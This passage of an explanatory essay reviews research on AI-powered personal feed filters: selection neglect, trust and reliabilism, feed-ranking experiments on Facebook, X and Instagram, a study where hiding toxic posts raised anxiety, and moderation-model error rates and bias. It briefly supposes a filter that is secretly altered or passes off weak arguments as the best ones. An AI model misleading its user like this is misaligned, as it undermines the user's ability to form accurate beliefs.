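Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers above 100 or below it, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Participants seem not to have thought of the missing numbers. They ignored these numbers even when the computer chose the visible ones at random, and did so more often when the visible ones were harder to average. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the error roughly in half. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no detectable difference. In earlier experiments, participants who could see what two others had concluded from the same selected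 numbers mostly kept their own estimates.

Users of a real feed may well do worse, because the feed is far more complicated than six numbers and they rarely know the filter's policy so precisely. But someone who installs a filter knows that it hides things, and a visible list of hidden posts, like the one in Imbue's Bouncer, might work as a permanent version of Enke's hint, though nobody seems to have tested this.

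In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) put a person in the filter's place. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. In theory, enough scepticism should stop people from hiding bad news for long. If diners assume the worst about any restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene grade, restaurants with good grades will display them, those with middling grades will follow so that nobody takes them for the worst, and soon only the worst will stay silent. The senders in the experiment predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

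Repeated feedback seems to have helped in this game but not in Enke's experiment. Perhaps the game was easier to learn from, since the receiver only had to think about one sender's silence. In both experiments, though, the researchers provided the feedback. Under full delegation, news that a belief was wrong would often have to pass through the same filter that helped produce the belief.

When a sender reveals some information, people don't necessarily become more careful about what it withholds. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders who could disclose two facts instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious of whatever they left out. The receivers didn't become more suspicious. Similarly, a filter that passes on a few unwelcome stories might look balanced without giving its user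 a reason to ask about those it left out.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the example of the ten reports. In the experiment, an informed sender chooses verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The design separates the effect of choosing which evidence to show from the effect of concealing it, and people's behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

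People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to mislead them. In Barron, Huck and Jehiel's *Everyday Econometricians* (2024), participants invested after learning how others' investments had turned out. They showed strong selection neglect, and more of it when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors probably avoid bad projects, so the results participants saw were better than a typical project would produce. Similarly, if a very capable filter removes nearly all the weak arguments for a view, its user may come to think that people who hold the view usually argue well.

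### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Members of an echo chamber may still hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Somebody in a bubble may therefore change their mind on hearing the missing argument, whereas a member of an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it.

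A personal filter could produce either a bubble or an echo chamber. Hiding and reranking remove voices, which tends to create a bubble. Annotation can build an echo chamber if the filter labels everyone on one side an "unreliable source" until the user stops taking that side seriously. The labels might be correct, but a person whose filter rightly warns them about a hundred frauds also learns to distrust outsiders, and they can't distinguish this from being misled.

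People in an information bubble often discover what they are missing by chance. If an AI filters everything they see, most of those chances disappear, so information left out by accident could stay hidden as long as information left out deliberately.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects as well as in each other. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep reconsidering whether it will hold. People with limited attention need this attitude, and a filter is of little use without it, since a user who reconsidered every hidden post might as well read the whole feed. A climber can at least inspect the rope before the next climb, but a user who has stopped asking whether the filter is right won't look for evidence that it's wrong.

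In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) asks how AI affects people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. The main example, adapted from another philosopher, is Claire, who grew up among racists and believed that white people were superior. She has since learned that no scientific evidence supports this, and she wants to give up the belief. Coeckelbergh thinks AI could make that harder in three ways. Somebody might target her with propaganda. Her feeds might surround her with people who share the old belief. Or AI systems might keep presenting statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success, without the causal explanation that would stop her from misreading them.

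Claire remains free to change her mind in all three cases. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to a supermarket that displays certain products prominently, where shoppers can still buy anything but some choices take more effort. Claire likewise has to make an effort to revise her old belief but not to keep it.

A personal filter that copied Claire's old reading habits would make that even harder. But she could also tell it to show her the best case against her old views, an option no ordinary feed offers. Coeckelbergh grants that digital technology can give people more control over their beliefs in some respects, and discusses risks without measuring how often they occur. Claire still needs to be able to tell whether the filter has followed her instruction. If it shows her weak arguments against racism and presents them as the best available, she may conclude that her old belief was right.

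### Could a filter give knowledge as a thermometer does?

People learn the temperature from thermometers and trust their eyes without knowing how either works. According to reliabilism, a leading theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. So if a filter reliably leads its user to true beliefs, the user can gain knowledge through it without being able to inspect it.

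*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that an AI system needn't understand the truth to give justified outputs, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, are researchers at Google, which sells AI systems. The paper is about "epistemic AI agents", meaning systems that pursue goals such as finding or organising information without continuous human input, and that affect what people come to know. It also accepts Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject alone.

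The comparison with instruments explains why the user doesn't have to understand the model, and it puts the burden on critics to show that filters are unreliable rather than merely mysterious. But it is less convincing as a guide to testing reliability, because a thermometer can be tested by checking its readings against the temperature, while a filter can mislead even when every item it shows is accurate. In the back treatment example, the filter showed three genuine reports and quoted each correctly, yet it left a trusting user far too confident. A test of a filter's reliability therefore has to measure the beliefs people end up with, including their beliefs about how much evidence there is on the other side.

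Filters also differ in how much they resemble instruments. Coeckelbergh cites a proposal by Freiman (2023) that beliefs formed through conversational AI need a separate category. They don't come from human testimony, because no person is the source, but they differ from instrument readings because they arrive in ordinary language. A filter that only hides posts is fairly close to an instrument, but one that rewrites posts shows the user its own sentences, which can be wrong in every way a person's can.

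Even with a suitable measure of reliability, reliabilism doesn't help people find out whether their own filter is reliable. Suppose two people use filters that look identical, one reliable and the other secretly altered. Reliabilism implies that the first person has knowledge and the second doesn't, but neither can use it to tell which filter they have. That may be acceptable for a theory of knowledge, but someone deciding whether to keep a filter needs to know whether it is reliable.

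Checking a filter against its own output can't show whether it is reliable. A driver might read "full" on the fuel gauge, conclude that the tank is full, and count this as another time the gauge was right. After a hundred such readings, the driver has learned nothing about the gauge's accuracy. Philosophers call this mistake bootstrapping. A user could easily make it by concluding that a filter is reliable because everything it has shown them over the years has been consistent.

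So the user needs the filter to be reliable and also needs some independent reason to believe that it is. Marchal and colleagues similarly say that trustworthy systems must have demonstrable competence, be open to falsification, and show good epistemic behaviour. The first two conditions imply that somebody can test the system and notice a failure. Following Hardwig, this needn't be the user. An outside group could test the filter, and the user could rely on that group, as patients rely on the agencies that test medicines.

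The group's findings must then reach the user by some route that the filter doesn't control. One possibility is for the user to read them before switching the filter on. This would be real evidence, and it means that a person who adopts full delegation after careful research is in a better position than one who grew up with it. But the evidence gets old, because a provider can change the model at any time, whereas nobody replaces the inside of a household thermometer overnight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the user starts out 95% sure the filter is sound, and that each month there is a 3% chance of an update that breaks it in a way nobody inside would notice. If nobody repairs the damage, then after two years the user should be only

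0.95 × 0.97²⁴ = 46%

sure that it is still sound.

To restore that confidence in the filter, the user would need fresh evidence from outside it, such as a friend's unfiltered phone, a printed newspaper, or a random sample of what the filter had hidden. Any of these would help, but someone who uses them regularly is no longer delegating everything. A user who does delegate everything can therefore have an independent reason to trust the filter only for a while after starting.

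## How much does changing a feed change its reader?

In Enke's laboratory, people who saw a selected set of numbers misjudged the average. Readers of a political feed, by contrast, already hold opinions and also hear about politics elsewhere. To measure a feed's effect on them, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then compared their attitudes with those of other users. Some experiments found no effect on political attitudes, and others found small ones. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different kinds of posts and their participants had been seeing different things beforehand.

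### Three experiments inside Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and could not censor the findings. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months.

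The first study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some were switched to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking algorithm for comparison. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change significantly.

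The second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) again found no significant change in attitudes, but participants without reshares knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshared posts spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Someone might well ask a personal filter to hide reshares because of their bad reputation. This result suggests that they would end up less informed, and they would have no obvious way to notice.

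Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the common worry about echo chambers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For about half of their 23,377 participants, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's political leaning. On a typical day, people in the comparison group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treated group saw 255 items, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than sources with the opposite leaning did.

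Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. A rise of that size would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. For affective polarization, they had enough participants to detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations.

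The researchers' explanations for finding no effect have opposite implications for a personal filter. One is that they may have changed too little of what people saw. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, someone who saw 267 items a day would see about 18 political ones, and Facebook was only a small part of most people's information. A filter on everything would change far more. The other explanation is that persuasion is difficult, especially during a heated election, in which case a larger change might not have had much effect either.

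Participants also compensated a little for the change. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the comparison group to click or comment on it, but they didn't noticeably turn to like-minded media outside Facebook.

The ordinary feed changed during the study too. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes might have had an effect. The temporary measures may therefore explain a good part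 of the difference between the feeds. This doesn't show that Facebook's normal algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes. Anyone who tests a personal filter will face the same problem, because the platform can alter the underlying feed during the test.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most participants in the chronological-feed experiment had presumably used the algorithmic feed for years, so the experiment tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test the effects of both starting and stopping without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic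 feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched the algorithm on | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
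| Think the criminal investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. After seven weeks they looked much like the long-standing algorithm users in the third column. Those who switched it off barely changed, and the estimate is precise enough that an equally large move to the left is very unlikely.

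To see why, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. News organisations' share fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose. People new to the algorithm started following conservative activists. If they had switched back at the end, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

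This helps explain the Facebook and Instagram results. If an algorithm has already influenced which accounts people follow, switching it off leaves much of that influence in place. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't measure how years of Facebook use had affected their participants before the experiment.

The explanation isn't certain. On average, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The direction of the shift also depended on how X ranked posts in the summer of 2023.

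The algorithm changed what some people thought about Ukraine, but it didn't change their party allegiance or how they felt about the two parties (affective polarization). An experiment designed to detect polarization can miss a push that moves everyone in the same direction, depending on how researchers score the surveys. Nyhan and colleagues scored people's issue positions by how consistent they were with one ideology. If an algorithm pushed everybody to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less, and the average might hardly change. There is no evidence that this happened on Facebook.

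Someone who tries a personal filter for a month to judge it will probably face a similar problem. If the filter introduced them to new accounts, they will probably still follow those accounts after removing it. A filter that only hides posts won't introduce accounts directly, although one like Bouncer also changes what X sends. In either case, the feed they return to will differ from the one they had before, so it is a poor baseline.

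### A language model between X and its users

The experiment closest to a real personal filter used the kind of browser extension described in the first section. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) first reported it, and *Science* published it as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model searched the "For You" feed for eight kinds of political hostility, such as support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and distrust of others. The extension treated a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

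The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension didn't change anyone's feed for the first three. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group. For another, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own comparison group. Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees.

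People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals are wide. Northeastern University's report on the published version rounds both effects to 2 degrees. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

The Facebook researchers had demoted everything that like-minded sources posted, including holiday photos, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other side. Their participants also saw more of these posts. About 32% of what they saw was political, partly because Piccardi's team had screened out people whose feeds had little politics, and 10.6% of all posts were hostile, or about 17 of the 158 an average participant saw each day. These differences probably explain much of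 why this experiment found an effect and the Facebook one didn't.

Nyhan and colleagues had wondered whether adding polarizing content might have a larger effect than removing it, but for ethical reasons they tested only a reduction. The extension experiment tested both. The reduction cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the increase raised it by only 23%, or about 11 inserted posts a day, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding hostile posts may therefore be more powerful than removing them, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure, and the extension may have put the extra posts in more prominent positions.

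In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. Those who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. In the survey at the end of the experiment, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable, but the change in feelings toward the other party still was.

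When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made. The figure includes the comparison groups, whose posts the extension left in their usual order, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the people with altered feeds missed the change. Still, few participants worked out what the extension did, even though they had knowingly installed software that could alter their feeds, which fits the earlier point that users can't see reranking by looking at the feed.

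Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything," and explained that removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. Reranking can therefore change how someone feels about other people without removing any posts.

### Five rankers for six months

A week-long test of one filter can't show whether an effect lasts or whether other filters would produce it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addressed both questions by testing five alternative feed algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Three were winning entries in a competition of the same name, and two were the researchers' own. Their browser extension assigned each of 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to a comparison group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

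The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each algorithm changed an index of affective polarization. The index combined the warmth ratings with answers to questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

| What the algorithm did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|
| Added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
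| Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 |
| Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up only | −0.015 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | −0.011 |
| All five together | −0.027 |

Only the first two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually, and the experiment was too small to establish that they were better than the others. The combined result is barely significant. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Taken alone, this narrowing falls slightly short of the usual standard of significance, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 degrees to almost no change.

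The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge is surprising, since one algorithm was meant mainly to add reliable news, up to 15% of the feed. Removing reshares from Facebook, by contrast, had made people less informed. The knowledge test may have been too crude to detect a small gain, because participants only judged whether five recent headlines were true or false in each survey.

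The effect may also differ between groups. Knowledge scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, but didn't change significantly among Democrats. This is one of two dozen subgroup results, so the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the algorithms made only the non-Democrats less informed.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, and acknowledges that the rankers never had proper user testing. A person choosing their own filter might well reject the rankers that reduced polarization most.

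More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but many removed it within a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so the losses probably didn't create the effect. But the results describe people willing to keep research software on their computers for months.

### How large is a change of two degrees?

The effect on polarization in the six-month experiment is very small for any one person. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The effect found on X, 0.12 standard deviations, is more than four times as large, but it concerns opinions about policy and current events. Feelings toward the parties didn't change in that experiment.

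Researchers often convert such numbers into years to make them easier to grasp. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as reversing about two and a half years of that rise. Piccardi and colleagues similarly describe their effects as worth about three years. The conversion is a reasonable way to show size, but it can make the interventions sound more powerful than they are, because the national rise has persisted for decades and nobody has checked whether participants' increased warmth lasted after they removed the extension.

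The two figures in degrees also measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth toward the other party, and Stray and colleagues report the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. That gap seems to have narrowed partly because people cooled toward their own party. A filter could therefore reduce affective polarization without making anyone like their opponents more.

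An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. It rises by 2 degrees if everyone becomes 2 degrees warmer, or if one person in ten becomes 20 degrees warmer and the rest don't change.

A small average effect can matter for a whole population even when it hardly matters for a typical reader. On X, switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. If a filter with a similar effect had ten million users, about 550,000 would give a different answer. Someone deciding whether to install it would care more about the chance that their own answer would change, which is about one in eighteen if all the changes go in one direction.

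### From one feed to everything

In all of these experiments, people could still watch television, read other websites and talk to friends. The six-month experiment also left feeds on phones unchanged, and on computers it altered only the first few dozen posts each time someone opened a feed. Its participants used the three sites on their computers for an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day. It would be surprising if such a small change in what they saw had transformed their politics.

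Experiments that change a person's feed leave their other sources unaltered, which may have kept the effects small. A personal AI that filtered everything would leave no unaltered sources, so its effects would probably be larger. This is an inference, since no experiment has come close to changing everything a person sees.

How much larger depends on why the measured effects were small, and a simple model gives two quite different answers. Suppose that

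change in attitude = responsiveness × share of political information altered × slant.

Responsiveness is how far a person moves toward what they see, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Slant is how far a completely responsive person would move if they saw only the altered material. All the numbers below are invented, and the slant is set at 40 degrees so that both cases produce the 2 degrees seen on X.

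| | Responsiveness | Share altered | Change in the experiment | Change if the filter altered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed is a small part of what people see | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 degrees | 20 degrees |
| People are hard to move | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 degrees | 4 degrees |

Full delegation would be ten times as powerful as the extension in the first case, but only twice as powerful in the second. The experiments don't show which case is right, because nobody measured how much of the participants' political information came from the altered feeds.

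Some evidence favours the first case. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left a platform entirely, which is a bigger change than reordering their feeds. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time, so these experiments are only a rough guide to what a larger filter would do.

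There is also evidence that people's attitudes are hard to change. Party allegiance didn't change in seven weeks on X, even when opinions about current events did. Longer exposure doesn't seem to have produced larger effects, either. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had X open for about 44 minutes a day on average, or around five hours over the treatment week. At eight and a half minutes a day, Stray and colleagues' participants would have spent about 14 hours on altered platforms in a hundred days, but the effect was no larger. If small changes added up, the longer experiment should have had a larger effect. The comparison is loose, because the two teams altered different posts and measured different things, but it suggests that the effect of a given change may level off quickly.

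Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have larger effects if a platform adopts them, for three reasons. The change would reach phones, people who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with others, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Only the first reason would apply to one person's private filter, because everyone else's feed would stay the same. The other two might apply if millions of people used filters with similar policies.

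The model also leaves out the user's relationship with their own filter, which could change the result. The experimenters chose the ranking and didn't tell participants what it was, whereas a person who writes their own policy at least knows what they asked for. That might make them more careful about what they see, or it could equally make them trust the selection more because they think of it as their own.

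On the evidence so far, attitudes are also the hardest thing to change. Facebook users who stopped seeing reshared posts knew less about the news after three months, but their politics stayed the same. A person who let an AI filter everything might therefore keep the same party and much the same feelings about the other one, but know less about events the filter left out.

Researchers could test which row of the table is closer to the truth by altering one of a person's news sources, then several, then nearly all of them, and measuring whether the effect grows in proportion. This is now technically possible because language models are cheap enough to run all day. A filter meant to mislead people would be hard to justify ethically, but researchers could start with one designed to inform them and measure how much more they learned.

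## What happens when a filter hides, labels or summarises?

Reranking keeps every post in the feed, and in experiments so far it changed people's attitudes only slightly. A personal filter can also remove a post, label it, or replace it with a summary. People became more anxious and depressed when nearly all the insults and abuse in their feeds were hidden, which is the most surprising result from these methods so far.

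### Six weeks without toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used Perspective, a Google service that predicts what share of people would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33, so it could hide a post that most people would have found acceptable.

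The researchers assigned 60% of participants at random to have toxic material hidden. For half of these, the extension also hid dehumanising language about opponents, but this addition made no detectable difference to the results. The other 40% formed two comparison groups. One kept its feeds unchanged, and the other lost random posts at about the same rate as the treated group lost toxic ones. The study ran once during the 2024 US election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. The study's adverts promised a paid chance to improve one's social media experience and didn't reveal what the extension did.

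The filter cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression on two standard questionnaires had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). A rise of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression scores by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale was 31% at the start, and the filter raised it by 12 percentage points. A small average change can produce an increase this large if many people were already near the cut-off.

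Hiding random posts had no detectable effect, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts rather than from gaps in the feed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the main reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Someone reading an angry argument can also see that other people are around and care about the same things, and the filter removed that along with the anger. The loneliness figure is less certain than the main result. It comes from 342 observations in the second run, because the first run's participants answered the loneliness questions only in a later survey. Including their answers lowers the estimate to 0.21.

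Other comparisons fit this explanation, although the researchers couldn't assign people to these groups at random. The filter did more harm to people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from pages and public figures. The estimated rise in symptoms was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics more than friendships. Independents were also much less affected than Democrats or Republicans.

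In this study, among Democrats and Republicans on Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's own party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear. The results on X were similar. A post could count as favouring a party just by attacking its opponents, so the filter probably removed some attacks the user agreed with. Someone who asks a filter to remove political hostility is probably thinking of hostility from the other side.

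Seeing less abuse hardly changed participants' beliefs about how common discrimination is or how generous other people are. If it had made them think society was kinder, they might plausibly have felt better, the opposite of the actual result.

The classifier's mistakes may also have contributed. By Perspective's estimate, six in ten readers would find a post that scores 0.4 acceptable, and some of these posts were probably friends teasing each other. The experiment can't show whether the harm came from losing this banter or from losing real hostility. A more accurate filter would reduce the harm only in the first case.

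The result needs to be replicated. The analysis covers only the 664 of 1,394 enrolled people who completed the six-week survey and used the extension, although the filter didn't noticeably affect who dropped out. None of them had asked for posts in their feeds to be hidden, and a person who chooses a filter might be relieved by the same change. The six-month experiment on five feed algorithms found no effect on well-being, even though one of the algorithms moved insults and outrage down the feed. Perhaps moving posts does less harm than removing them, or that experiment changed too little of what people saw.

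Treated participants were no more likely than the others to report a change in their experience of social media. They apparently became lonelier without suspecting the extension, even though on Facebook it replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment". Someone who installs Bouncer knows that it hides posts, but if they felt worse a month later, they might well blame something else, such as work.

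The extension's logs don't support Imbue's promise that X will soon stop sending the kinds of posts that Bouncer hides. Over six weeks, the platforms sent treated users about as much toxic material as everyone else (8.6% of posts against 7.8%, a difference that could be due to chance). X may respond differently to other kinds of posts, but this is the only measurement of the effect discussed so far.

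### Why an accurate filter can still hide mostly the wrong posts

A filter makes a false positive when it flags a post it should have left alone, and a false negative when it misses an unwanted post. Users can see false negatives in their feed, but they see false positives only if they look through what the filter hid. A user who judges the filter by the feed alone will therefore tend to make it stricter.

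In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues measured both kinds of error on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They judged 1,000 randomly chosen posts by hand and found that only 2.7% broke Bluesky's rules on matters such as pornography, threats and intolerance. They then gave several AI models the full policy of about 3,000 words and asked them to judge the same posts. The table converts their results into numbers of posts, assuming that 27 of the 1,000 broke the rules.

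| System | Posts flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 33 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 43 | 18 | 25 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51 | 16 | 35 | 11 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged only 15 of the 973 acceptable posts, or 1.5%. Yet those 15 made up 45% of everything it flagged. The reason is that acceptable posts are so much more common, as a formula makes clear. Let p be the share of posts that break the rules, r the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags. Then

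share of flagged posts that deserve it = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.027, r = 0.67 and f = 0.015, this gives 0.55, meaning that 55% of flagged posts deserve the flag. Gemini also judged a set of posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% of which broke the rules. In that set, 88% of the posts Gemini flagged deserved the flag. A provider that tested its filter on posts like these could honestly advertise that 88% of its flags are correct, but on an ordinary feed only 55% would be.

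Someone who saw 200 posts a day through such a filter would lose about three acceptable ones daily, or about 1,100 a year. These figures are rough because they depend on only about 27 rule-breaking posts, and researchers rather than professional moderators judged them.

A personal filter may well do worse, because its instructions are usually shorter. In experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, models flagged roughly twice as many posts when given brief descriptions of each category as when given detailed rules and exceptions. Bouncer's users type only a phrase or two. A user who writes "rude people" hasn't said whether that includes someone swearing at a football result, and these experiments suggest that the model will tend to hide too much.

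Giving the model examples didn't solve the problem. With ten typical cases of each violation, Gemma 4 caught 92% of the rule-breaking posts, up from 67%, but only 31% of the posts it flagged were actual violations, down from 42%. The models did much worse when the examples were past violations similar to the post being checked, and flagged far too many posts as rude. A filter that learns from posts its user has thrown away could easily develop the same fault.

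When given the full policy, none of the four systems in the table flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as newspapers, universities and governments, so all their false positives came from the other sets. A filter like this would let official sources through and wrongly flag posts from ordinary people, including the user's friends.

### Whose posts the filter gets wrong

Classifiers are more likely to mistake some people's ordinary speech for abuse. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on all five sets labelled tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this and later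 work, including a study in which a widely used toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with real ones, and the service scored the words without taking account of the joking intent.

Reclaimed slurs are a difficult case, because the same word can express affection within a group and contempt from outside it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers measured the systems' agreement with these judgments using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the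 slur reclaimed by Black Americans, where nearly every score was below zero.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after Chance and Chang had given them explicit definitions. WildGuard, a model built for safety checks on chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of the systems were old by 2026, so the latest models may do better. But Perspective, which decided what to hide in the six-week experiment, was among the weaker systems. That makes it more likely that some of the posts it hid as "toxic" were friendly.

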